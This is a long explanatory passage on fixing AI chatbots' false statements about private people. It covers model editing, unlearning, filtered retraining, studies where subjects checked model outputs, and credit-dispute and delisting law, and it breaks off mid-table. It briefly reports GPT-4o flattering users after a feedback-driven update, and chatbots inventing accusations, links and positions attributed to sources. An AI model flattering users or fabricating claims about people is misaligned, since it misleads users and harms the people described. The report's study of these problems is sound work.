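Here ᵀ marks a transposed vector, and C, estimated from a large sample of text, summarizes which keys the model normally uses. Multiplying W′ by k₀ gives exactly v₀, so the new fact is stored. Of all the matrices that do this, W′ changes the existing memories least, measured by the total squared change in their values.

The equation also shows who else the edit affects. For another person with key k, the value moves by r times the change made for Dana, where

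r = (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The edit does not change that person's value if r is zero, and moves it by 30% of Dana's change if r is 0.3. A namesake whose name produces the same key has an r of 1, so the edit gives both women the same birthday. Words before the name, such as an employer or a town, can make the keys differ, but a landlord may type only the name.

ROME changes one fact at a time. In a follow-up method called MEMIT, Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of facts together and spread the changes over several layers. Its basic update for one layer is

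W′ = W + RKₙᵀ(C + KₙKₙᵀ)⁻¹

where Kₙ contains the keys for all the new facts and R contains the differences between the desired values and the current ones. MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so it does not insert each new fact exactly. The step of locating a fact also turned out to matter less than it first seemed. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where restoring activity had the largest effect was often not the best one to edit.

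### One birth date through the tests

Researchers usually test an edit in three ways. To test success, they would ask the model for Dana's date of birth in the wording used for the edit. To test paraphrases, they would ask "When is Dana's birthday?" To test for side effects, a measure called specificity, they would check that the dates of birth for similar people hadn't changed. On GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, ROME scored 100% for success, 96% for paraphrases and 75% for specificity, down from 78% before any edit.

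These scores were easier to achieve than they sound, because that test counted an edit as successful if the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one. An edited model could rank 2 November above 14 March, answer "3 June", and still pass. This is a serious weakness for birth dates, because a model that guesses may have no single wrong date to compare with the correct one.

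A useful correction must also change the model's other claims that depend on the date. A model that gives Dana's birthday as 2 November 1984 should not also say that she is 45, or that she was an adult in January 2001, when she was 16. Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for these consequences and found that the editing methods often failed to make the related changes. They failed because an edit ties a new answer to a name without reworking other answers that may have been derived from the old date.

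Two studies from 2025 tested editing under more realistic conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Wanli Yang and colleagues took questions from ordinary question-answering benchmarks, edited the correct answers into open models, and let the models write complete answers. Success averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Most of the gap arose because earlier tests fed models the correct answer word by word. For Dana's date, such a test would supply "2 November" before checking whether the next word was "1984", even if the model had begun with "14 March". It would also cut off the answer at the right length, so the model could not go on to contradict itself.

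Yang and colleagues then made edits one after another, as a provider answering complaints would have to. The methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. A provider could reach that number within a year. If only 2% of the correction requests OpenAI received in 2024 concerned ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI would have had about 1,500 edits to make.

Another weakness of earlier studies is that they often inserted deliberately false facts, or never checked whether the model was wrong to begin with. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Baixiang Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead used more than 6,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. Methods with nearly perfect scores on older tests did considerably worse on these questions. When a question required the corrected fact as one step in reasoning, editing the weights sometimes left the model less accurate than before.

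Newer methods cope better with many edits. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, restricts each change to directions that have almost no effect on the keys of facts it wants to preserve. If K₀ contains those keys and Δ is the proposed change to the weights, the method first multiplies Δ by a matrix P chosen so that PK₀ is approximately zero. It then follows that

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

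After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 99% for success and MEMIT scored 66%. With AlphaEdit, specificity still fell from about 89% before editing to 68%. These scores come from the older kind of test, which compares two possible answers, so they don't show that 99% of the corrected facts would appear in ordinary conversation. The drop in specificity is more worrying for a provider, because an edit that corrects Dana's date could create an error about a stranger who has no reason to check.

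### Unlearning and the recovery of facts

Editing supplies a new fact, while unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen the old data. One common approach reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it, and continues normal training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. In simplified form, the method minimizes

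loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ controls how strongly the model forgets. If λ is too small, the fact survives, and if it is too large, the model loses other knowledge or produces nonsense.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that removing a person's information from a trained model in this way is not currently feasible. Training spreads the influence of each document across billions of weights, each adjustment depends on earlier ones, and the company keeps no record of which data changed which weight. This explains why nobody can find and delete one entry, but it doesn't rule out making the model less likely to produce the information, which most unlearning methods attempt.

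Experiments suggest that these methods often hide facts without removing them. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained models to forget a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The two groups of facts were independent, so the retraining could not have taught the models the answers to the test. The models still recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining.

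In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered facts that models had been trained to forget, without any retraining. They used quantization, a routine way to make a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. Models treated with unlearning methods that also protect general abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantization to four bits per weight, the average rose to 83%. These methods change each weight very little to avoid damaging the model, and rounding can undo such a small change. For example, if a weight moves from 0.412 to 0.405, both values round to 0.4.

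These results matter most for models that people can download. They matter less for ChatGPT, because a landlord who uses it cannot retrain it, and OpenAI could test for leaks after compressing a model. Still, the results support noyb's concern that data may remain inside a model after it stops appearing in the answers. A regulator that wanted proof of deletion would need to try to recover the data, not just ask the chatbot a few questions.

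More thorough methods need almost as much computing power as training a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then damaged a copy of it with random noise and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model's answers. The copy resisted attempts to recover the knowledge about as well as a model trained from scratch without the data, and producing it took 60 to 80% of the computing power. No provider would use that much to remove one person's birthday, though it could process many requests together.

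Unlearning is also poorly suited to invented accusations such as the one against Holmen, because there is no known source text to unlearn. Unlearning the true facts about him might have made the story less convincing, but it would not have stopped the model from inventing another crime.

### Retraining from filtered data

noyb considers full retraining the only sure remedy for Holmen, and providers train new models regularly anyway. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and that it now masks names, telephone numbers and other identifying details of private people in training text. It also says that it filters the data of people who have asked for deletion out of future training runs.

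Removing information from the training data works better than trying to remove it from the model afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological weapons out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model with web search could still read about Dana online.

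But a model without data about Dana may still guess, as Kalai and colleagues' result implies. Masking her correct date of birth could make a wrong date more likely, unless later training teaches the model to decline. Retraining would protect her privacy, but it would not meet her request for accuracy unless the new model gave the right date or declined to give one.

The table compares the remedies for a provider that has already accepted a subject's report. The speeds are rough estimates.

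| Remedy | Speed | Durability | Collateral harm | Error corrected or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a name | Hours | Lasts while the provider keeps the rule; may not cover the API or downloaded models | High: suppresses true information and affects namesakes | Hidden |
| Filter on one claim | Hours to days | Same, but new wording or a new false claim can escape | Low if accurate; may block discussion of the error | Hidden |
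| Hidden note about the person | Hours | Lasts while the note is in use | Requires a file on the subject; may reach the wrong namesake | Corrected in the answer, not in the weights |
| Web search before answering | Hours | Depends on what the search finds each time | May disclose more personal information | Corrected if a reliable page exists |
| Correcting a web page or search index | Days to weeks | Good if the page caused the error | Low for a correction; removing a page also hides its true content | Corrected at the source, or hidden if the page is removed |
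| Training the model to decline | Weeks to months | Good, but needs testing in each new model | Refusals of legitimate questions | Hidden, with an honest admission of ignorance |
| Model editing | Minutes to make, longer to test | Weak after many edits; lost when a new model replaces the old one | Can change facts about other people | Corrected, though implied facts may stay wrong |
| Unlearning | Hours to days, plus testing | Often reversible through retraining or compression | Can damage related knowledge | Usually hidden |
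| Retraining on filtered data | Months | Best for removing data, but the model may still guess | Loss of useful information about people | Removed from the weights, not replaced with the truth |

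## Studies that asked subjects to check what was said about them

Most of these remedies start when the subject reports an error, and nobody knows how many subjects never do. That number can't be estimated from lawsuits. A better method is to choose people who have not complained, show them what a system produces about them, and ask whether it is true. American researchers did this with credit reports in 2012, and others have since tried something similar with language models.

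### Credit reports in 2012

Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, to study how accurate credit reports are. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the main study to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. In it, 1,001 randomly selected consumers reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports from the three national bureaus. A trained assistant helped each person look for errors that could affect their credit. The researchers encouraged anyone who found an error to dispute it, then obtained new reports to check for changes.

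| Outcome | Participants | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a potentially important error and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Won some change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit tier | About 50 | 5% |

Most disputes succeeded, but only about one in five people who filed a dispute moved to a tier where borrowing would probably cost less.

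The study counted any change after a dispute as confirmation of an error. This test is imperfect because a bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify, so a real debt can disappear when the lender doesn't reply. A false entry can also survive a dispute if the lender checks it against the same faulty record. Few people will dispute an error in their favour, such as a late payment missing from the report.

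In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC returned to 121 participants who still had unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and the follow-up did not establish whether they were right. The other 37 now accepted that the information was correct, so subjects seem to make mistakes about themselves too, at least about old bills, though Dana is much less likely to be mistaken about whether a court convicted her of fraud.

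Credit reports are easier to study than chatbots because the subject can check the same bureau file that a lender reads. With a chatbot, researchers have to decide which questions to ask about the subject, how to word them, and how many times to ask them.

### GPT-4o's guesses about 303 people

For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built the Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2), a tool that lets people check what language models say about them. They recruited 303 adults in 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant entered their full name, picked three of 50 personal features, and typed in the true answers.

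The tool then sent OpenAI's GPT-4o unfinished sentences about the participant, such as "Dana's residence is Ho", with instructions to output only the completed last word. Each feature had about 100 prompts, using up to five wordings. Some prompts ended with two letters from the participant's true answer, and the others ended with one of 20 random pairs. The tool ranked the answers, mainly by how often each appeared, and the participant marked whether the top one was right.

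Participants marked 45% of the top answers as correct. The results varied widely by feature:

| Feature | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |

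The overall figure depends heavily on which features people chose to test. It would fall to about 26% without the first four in the table and hair colour, which was also popular and easy to guess.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model had learned anything about the person. The model may have inferred a native language from a surname, or given the answer that is right for most people. In the clearest example, eight participants chose the question of how many people they had killed, and the top answer was right for seven of them, presumably because it was zero.

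One can estimate how much of a score reflects recall by subtracting the lucky guesses. If a is the share of correct answers and g is the chance that a guess based on the name alone is right, the share recalled is

r = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Accuracy for sex or gender was 94%. If guessing from first names alone is right 94% of the time, the estimated recall rate is zero, but if it is right 90% of the time, the estimate rises to 40%. Because the estimate is so sensitive to the guessing rate, the result for sex or gender is almost useless for estimating recall. Dates of birth are much more informative, because a blind guess at the full date has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right. GPT-4o gave the right date for two of 44 people, so it probably recalled very few.

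Other results also suggest that much of the model's accuracy came from guessing based on names. Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among the rest. It was slightly lower for people with rare names than for people with common names (46% against 50%), although people with rare names should be easier to recall because the model has fewer namesakes to confuse them with.

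Staufer and Morehouse point to two results that favour recall. First, accuracy was 61% for information that participants had seen or put online and 32% for the rest. But this comparison mixes different features. Most people said their sex or gender was online, and the model nearly always got that right. Occupation was online for 25 of the 30 people who chose it, yet the model got only two right.

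Second, the model did well even on less common traits such as blue eyes, which it could not have done by always answering "brown". The test may have helped, though. The random letter pairs always included a vowel, whereas "blue", "brown", "green" and "grey" all begin with two consonants, so only the pair from the participant's own answer could point to the right colour. The tool compares each answer with what the model produces for an unnamed person, which should reduce the effect of this hint, but a run without the true letters would have been a better test.

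Staufer and Morehouse also tried 100 invented names on eight models. No model can recall facts about people who don't exist, so these answers show what each model produces by default. Most models were less consistent than they were about famous people, but some still settled firmly on answers such as "ambidextrous" for handedness. A subject who gets the same wrong answer ten times may therefore be seeing a default that the model would give for any unfamiliar name. A second paper on the project, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), concludes that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer comes from memory, inference or guessing.

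A landlord doesn't care how a model arrived at a true answer. But guesses based on names are wrong for people who don't fit the pattern, such as a woman with a Portuguese surname who grew up speaking Finnish, and a model can make many errors about these people even when its average accuracy is high.

The study can't show how often ordinary users see such errors, because GPT-4o is an old model and the instructions didn't let it decline to answer. The participants also mostly avoided the most damaging topics. In a separate survey by the same researchers, people were most worried about a model producing their phone number, residence or medical condition, but only four of the 303 participants tested a phone number and nine a medical condition. Three tested criminal convictions, the subject of many of the lawsuits, and two of them marked the top answer wrong, but three people are far too few to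 support an error rate.

### A year of invented memories

Before such tools existed, people checked chatbots' answers about themselves informally. A writer in Prospect repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his own biography and found that some errors recurred. A subject can discover recurring errors more easily than the changing birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai. In another early test, quoted by the University of Maryland, a computer scientist requested five biographies, some of people he knew well, and found blunders in all of them.

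*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines a book of 366 daily entries that Renze, a professional author, drafted with OpenAI's models. The entries are about her own life and written in the first person. The models received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her records. An AI auditor then compared the anecdote in each entry with her memoirs, talks and other writing.

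It found support for only 12 of the 366 anecdotes. Another 227 placed an invented scene in a real setting or among real people, 108 had no basis in the record, and 19 contradicted the record, for instance by mentioning children she does not have. The 12 supported anecdotes were mostly facts about her public career or stories she had told in public for years.

Renze calls the other 96.7% verification failures and does not claim that all of them are false. A true account of an event she never wrote about would also fail the test. She could have settled many of these cases from memory, but she ruled on only four points. One of her rulings overturned the auditor, which had flagged true statements about her education as false. She could correct this mistake at once, though the auditor had made it with access to hundreds of thousands of words by and about her.

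Two other AI raters each reviewed a sample of 60 entries. They broadly agreed with the auditor on how many anecdotes the record confirmed, but not on how to classify the rest. The share that combined a real setting with an invented scene ranged from 43% to 82% across raters. Giving the models extracts from her writing helped, but 83% of the new anecdotes still failed.

The 96.7% figure is weak evidence of what happens when a stranger asks a chatbot who Renze is, because asking for a new memory every day without providing any memories to draw on is close to asking for fiction. The method offers a more useful lesson, which is that an archive can confirm what a subject has already recorded, but she is still needed to check everything else.

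### Newsrooms that graded answers about the news

Organizations can also check answers that mention them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest such checks. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and the handling of opinion.

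"News Integrity in AI Assistants" (EBU and BBC, 2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Those figures are mostly about news, and the journalists were usually acting as ordinary fact-checkers. Only some of the errors concerned the broadcasters themselves, and even then an outsider could often have found them:

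| Error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope after his death | Anyone |
| Perplexity changed a union leader's words from a BBC article | Anyone who opened the article |
| ChatGPT wrongly claimed that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information for questions about the World Cup | ZDF at once, or anyone who searched its website |
| Gemini credited statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News in Canada but linked only to other sources | Anyone could see that the links were wrong, but CBC was best placed to check whether it had ever made the statements |
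| Assistants invented links to pages on the website of NRK, Norway's public broadcaster | Anyone could see that the links failed, but NRK could tell most easily that the pages had never existed |

The last two are closest to Dana's problem. NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a controversial subject might think it had quietly removed an article. A reader cannot easily tell a deleted page from an invented one, and even NRK's denial might sound like a cover-up. A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team lists false claims about what a source has available as a separate type of error.

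Broadcasters also caught subtler errors because they knew their own work. Radio France recognized that Gemini had presented one of its satirical programmes as factual reporting about Elon Musk. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not made one. Any careful reader could see that this doesn't follow, but GPB had the strongest reason to object because the answer attributed to it a position it had never taken.

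The test questions differed from what an ordinary user would type because they began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suspects this may be why Gemini kept crediting broadcasters without linking to them. The graders also had an interest in the result, because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and CBC is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI. The published examples are specific enough for outsiders to check, but other graders might have drawn the line between "some" and "significant" problems elsewhere.

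The figures also describe products from mid-2025, when the assistants were improving. In a similar BBC test six months earlier, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW. Between the two tests, the share of answers the BBC reviewed that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, though the assistants' versions and the questions were not identical.

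A similar test for Wolf River Electric and its competitors would need questions that customers ask, such as whether a company has faced lawsuits or complaints. Each company could grade the answers about itself, and a researcher could check the company's objections against court records.

### People without a Wikipedia page

Researchers have usually checked AI-written biographies against Wikipedia rather than asking their subjects, as FActScore has done since 2023. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it leaves out people without a Wikipedia article, about whom models tend to have the least information.

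Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o on the birth dates of ordinary participants and of 100 famous people with extensive Wikipedia coverage. At least 83% of the dates it selected for the famous people were right, compared with 4% of its top answers for the participants. The scoring rules differed somewhat between the two groups, but not by enough to explain the gap. A benchmark based on the famous group would have suggested that the model is fairly reliable on birth dates, even though it was nearly always wrong about the ordinary participants.

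Errors about rarely mentioned people may also differ in kind from errors about celebrities. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits the models' ability to reconstruct details unique to one person. Answers about such people should therefore tend towards stereotypes and defaults, and a test on celebrities will contain few errors of this kind.

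Even when a person has a Wikipedia article, it rarely covers why they left a job or whether they have been ill, so the benchmark can count both true and invented claims about these things as unsupported. The article may also be wrong, and then the benchmark penalizes a model for giving the right answer.

### Random samples and volunteers

Replacing Wikipedia with subjects only helps if the researchers choose the right subjects. In a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p report an error, the 95% margin is approximately

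1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a sample of 1,000 people and a rate of 26%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the rate in the whole population is probably between 23.3% and 28.7%.

The formula doesn't work for volunteers, who may come forward because they already suspect an error. If 10% of people have a serious error in a chatbot's answers about them, and they are three times as likely as others to volunteer, the study will find a rate of 25%. With 100,000 volunteers, the formula would give a margin of error of less than 0.3 percentage points around this wrong figure.

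Studies that rely on volunteers can also underestimate a problem. The LMP2 participants were mostly young men, many of them from Poland and Portugal, and were perhaps more willing than most people to disclose personal information. Someone who fears what a model might produce about an old conviction may not want to type their name into a research tool.

Random selection reduces these biases but doesn't remove them, because people can refuse. Suppose researchers invite 3,000 people, 1,000 accept and 260 of those (26%) find an error. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 2,000 who refused would have found an error, to 75%, if all of them would have. Refusals are rarely so one-sided, but the 2.7-point margin of error doesn't account for them.

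The FTC's second pilot study found confirmed material errors for 7 of 128 participants (5.5%), according to its *Third Interim Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the FACT Act* (2008). The FTC warned that a national estimate would require a much larger and more representative sample. In a study four years later, 21% of participants won a change. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the two studies must have differed in who took part or in what they counted as an error.

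To get a comparable figure for chatbots, researchers could draw people at random from a population register and ask a chatbot the same questions about each of them, including whether they have a criminal record. Subjects then could not skip the sensitive topics. The researchers would also have to keep the true answers out of the prompts and let the chatbot decline to answer or search the web, as it could if a landlord were asking.

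They would need to repeat each question, since answers vary, but repetition can't replace a large sample. If m people each check k answers, and the correlation between errors about the same person is ρ, the answers are worth only about

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 10 answers about each of 1,000 people are worth about 1,800 independent answers, while 5 answers about each of 2,000 people are worth about 3,300.

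Such a survey would still weight Dana, who may be applying for ten flats in a month, the same as someone nobody ever looks up. Only the providers' logs show how often people ask about private individuals. A researcher who used those logs to find Dana and ask her to check an answer would also reveal that somebody had asked about her.

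## Whether subjects' reports can serve as feedback and oversight

A subject report is a subject's claim that an AI output about them is false. Random surveys of subjects are expensive and rare, but subjects already send these reports to providers, regulators and courts as complaints. The evidence required depends on how the reports are used. A provider can use a report to fix a single answer or to improve its model, and a regulator can use many reports to judge how often a system fails.

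### What each use requires

The provider needs the answer's text to fix a single answer, preferably with the question and the date, and a reason to doubt the claim. A weaker reason is enough when the remedy is mild. If Dana sends in the landlord's screenshot and no source supports the fraud conviction, the provider can stop repeating the accusation without learning whether it is true. If she wants the chatbot to give her birth date as 2 November 1984, she should have to prove the date and her identity, because otherwise anyone could plant a false date.

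To improve a model, engineers also need to know what caused the error. A wrong birth date may be a guess, while a false claim that someone was convicted may come from a namesake's record, and these errors need different fixes. The reports don't have to be representative for this purpose. One complaint from a court reporter whom a chatbot calls a criminal is enough reason to test the chatbot on a thousand other court reporters.

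Subjects' reports must be correct if they are used as feedback, because a model trained on unchecked complaints could learn to deny real convictions. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

To calculate an error rate from complaints, a regulator needs to know how many answers about people the system gave and how many errors went unreported. Five hundred complaints could come from a system that is wrong about one person in ten or one in a million. The regulator also has to count people rather than submissions, which can be hard, as it has been with American credit complaints.

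### The steps of a credit dispute

American credit bureaus have handled disputes from the subjects of their reports since the 1970s. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (U.S. Code, Title 15) sets deadlines for most of the process. It calls the company that supplied an entry, such as a lender or debt collector, the "furnisher".

| What the bureau must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send the dispute to the furnisher, with all relevant information from the consumer | 5 business days |
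| Finish a free investigation | 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more relevant information |
| If it rejects the dispute as frivolous, explain why and what information is missing | 5 business days after deciding |
| Correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable | Promptly after investigating |
| Send the consumer the results and a revised report | 5 business days after finishing |
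| Tell the consumer if a deleted entry returns, which requires the furnisher to certify that it is accurate | 5 business days after the entry returns |

The duty to delete unverifiable entries would help Dana most. A chatbot provider has nothing to verify the claim that she was convicted, so it would have to withdraw it.

The act also requires the bureau, at the consumer's request, to tell earlier recipients that it has deleted the entry, going back two years for employers and six months for others, such as landlords. A chatbot provider could use its logs to send a similar notice, at least to a landlord with an account.

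If the investigation doesn't settle the dispute, the consumer can add a short statement to the file, and later reports must mention the dispute. Such a statement would be a poor remedy for an invented crime, because a landlord who reads that Dana disputes her fraud conviction will probably still choose someone else.

### Checks that repeat the error

Bureaus and furnishers exchange disputes through an automated system called e-OSCAR. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), which argues for stricter rules, says the bureaus reduce a dispute to a two- or three-digit code and accept whatever the furnisher replies, even when the consumer has a court judgment showing that they don't owe the debt. The check can then repeat the furnisher's error and make it look confirmed.

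The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sued the credit bureau Experian over this practice in January 2025. The CFPB alleges, as summarized in its *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, that Experian routinely only forwarded disputes and adopted the furnisher's answer, despite having evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. It also alleges that Experian accepted answers that were illogical on their face. In October 2025 the court rejected Experian's argument that some of the claims came too late, but it has not decided whether the allegations are true.

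An AI provider would make the same mistake if it asked a model whether the model's own claim was true, as the Aachen court suggested Google could have done.

The lawsuit also alleges that debts Experian had deleted came back under the name of a new furnisher because Experian did not match the new entry with the old one. As in James Keene's case, a provider that blocks one wording of a claim about a life sentence has the same problem when its model rewords the claim.

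The centre also criticizes courts that excuse bureaus from investigating a dispute if the bureaus can describe it as "legal". In a Florida case, an identity thief had pleaded guilty, but the bureau and the lender still refused to remove the debt from the victim's report, and the court found neither liable. OpenAI similarly tells people that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. Declining to investigate is reasonable when the evidence conflicts, but not when the subject has supplied conclusive proof.

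### From 352,400 complaints to 6.6 million

The CFPB also runs the largest existing experiment in using subjects' complaints for oversight. It must forward certain complaints to the credit bureaus, which have to review them and report back. The CFPB also reports to Congress every year. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. The 2025 figure covers all financial products, but 5.8 million of those complaints concerned credit reports and similar background reports. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that monthly credit reporting complaints rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to a peak of more than 460,000 in October 2025.

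These CFPB figures count complaints, so they do not show how many people found an error. One person can file several complaints by naming up to four companies in a single session and returning the next month. The National Consumer Law Center treats the count as a number of people when it writes that 5 million people complained about the three largest bureaus in 2025.

Differences between states are another reason to be cautious about complaint counts. Based on 2020 census populations, Georgia's residents submitted about 22 times as many complaints per person as Vermont's. Credit reports may well be worse in Georgia, but they are almost certainly not 22 times worse. Most of the gap must come from differences in how readily people complain, or in who complains for them.

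The CFPB attributes the growth in complaints partly to credit repair companies, social media influencers and AI tools that flood it with repetitive or baseless ones. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these. That bureau either received nearly all the fraudulent complaints or suspected fraud much more readily than other companies did.

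At the same time, the three largest bureaus reported closing more complaints with non-monetary relief, usually a change to a credit report. The CFPB counts 1.3 million such closures in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. The surge therefore included many complaints that led to changes, along with many that didn't. These closures are not a count of errors, because companies defined relief differently and may have deleted true entries they could not verify. The CFPB concludes that it cannot rely on the data to reflect actual market conditions until it fixes these problems.

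Consumers and credit bureaus can disagree even about whether a consumer has complained before. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which covers complaints from January 2024 to June 2025, about 90% of consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the credit bureau. Experian's records largely matched these accounts, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. An AI provider could prevent such disagreements about AI errors by giving every report a number and a dated receipt. A receipt could also serve as evidence in court, where Robby Starbuck and Keene must show what Google knew and when.

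Only Equifax recorded any errors by furnishers in that period. A bureau that doesn't record where an error came from can correct it but will learn little about preventing the next one.

The CFPB tightened access to its complaint system in 2026. In February, as Banking Dive reported, it began requiring people to attest that they had contacted a credit bureau first, and that either 45 days had passed or the dispute was no longer pending. It also introduced two-factor authentication for online accounts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) adds that the CFPB is considering a new response category for complaints from people who did not contact a credit bureau first.

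In a reply published by the Consumer Federation of America, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to go to the credit bureaus first. Some of the new rules seem sensible, since a bureau can't fix an error nobody has reported to it. But WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB also proposed cutting its complaint-handling team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025. If complaints fall after that, nobody will be able to tell whether credit reports have improved.

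### Delisting search results in Europe

Under American credit law, credit bureaus must verify disputed entries, whereas under European law on search results, the subject must provide the evidence. In case C-460/20, two managers of an investment group asked Google to stop showing articles that criticized the group's investment model in searches for their names, saying the articles contained false claims. Google refused, partly because it did not know whether the claims were accurate.

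The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) summarizes the ruling, which requires the person to show that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They have to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need a judgment against the website. If the evidence is sufficient, Google must remove the link and cannot invoke freedom of information to keep it.

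If the evidence does not make the inaccuracy obvious, Google may refuse, and it has no duty to investigate further. The person can then turn to a regulator or a court. Once Google learns of such proceedings, it must warn users that someone is contesting the content.

Max Schrems could satisfy this test with his birth certificate, and Dana might with a clean extract from the criminal register. But the rule was made for articles by other people, who might be able to defend them. If a provider's own system invented the accusation, no author's work needs protecting, so the provider has less reason to demand proof from the subject. The Munich court therefore put the burden on Google for the most damaging claims.

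By 16 February 2025, people had sent Google 1.73 million requests to delist 6.8 million web addresses, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Google had delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had finished reviewing. The rate has risen. It was 44.5% for the first five years, according to *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, by Google employees Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019). Surfshark, which sells privacy software, calculated from Google's data that it was over 60% for 2024.

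None of these percentages measures how often subjects are right about an error, because people can also ask Google to remove true information that is private or out of date, and the published rates combine all grounds. Bertram and colleagues found that approval ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the kind of personal information on the page. The overall rate could therefore rise just because more people ask for the removal of home addresses and fewer for the removal of political criticism.

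The volume of requests is more informative. Google received about 177,000 in 2024, roughly 10% more than in 2023, while complaints to the CFPB nearly doubled. Google's form probably discourages mass filing because it requires exact web addresses, an explanation and a document proving identity. Part of the difference may also come from what each organization counts, since Google stopped counting automated spam in 2017, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. Google's figures end before the steepest rise in American complaints.

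### A hundred true reports from 10,000 errors

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 false answers about people in a year. If 5% of them reach their subjects, and 20% of those 500 people complain to the provider, it receives 100 true reports. Suppose it also receives 100 reports from people who are mistaken or want to hide something true. Half of the 200 reports are then correct, and the correct ones cover 1% of the chatbot's false answers.

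Checking subjects' reports takes time, and reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose a provider receives 200 reports, of which 100 are true. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each report and costs $60 an hour, the provider spends $6,000, or $60 for each true report. If reviewers accept 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones, they accept 110 reports, of which 90 (82%) are true. They leave ten real errors in place and remove 20 true statements.

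The table changes one assumption at a time, except that in the third row the false reports grow along with the true ones.

| Case | True reports | False reports | Share of all errors reported | Checking cost per true report | Accepted reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 100 | 100 | 1% | $60 | 82% |
| Mass filing multiplies false reports by ten | 100 | 1,000 | 1% | $330 | 31% |
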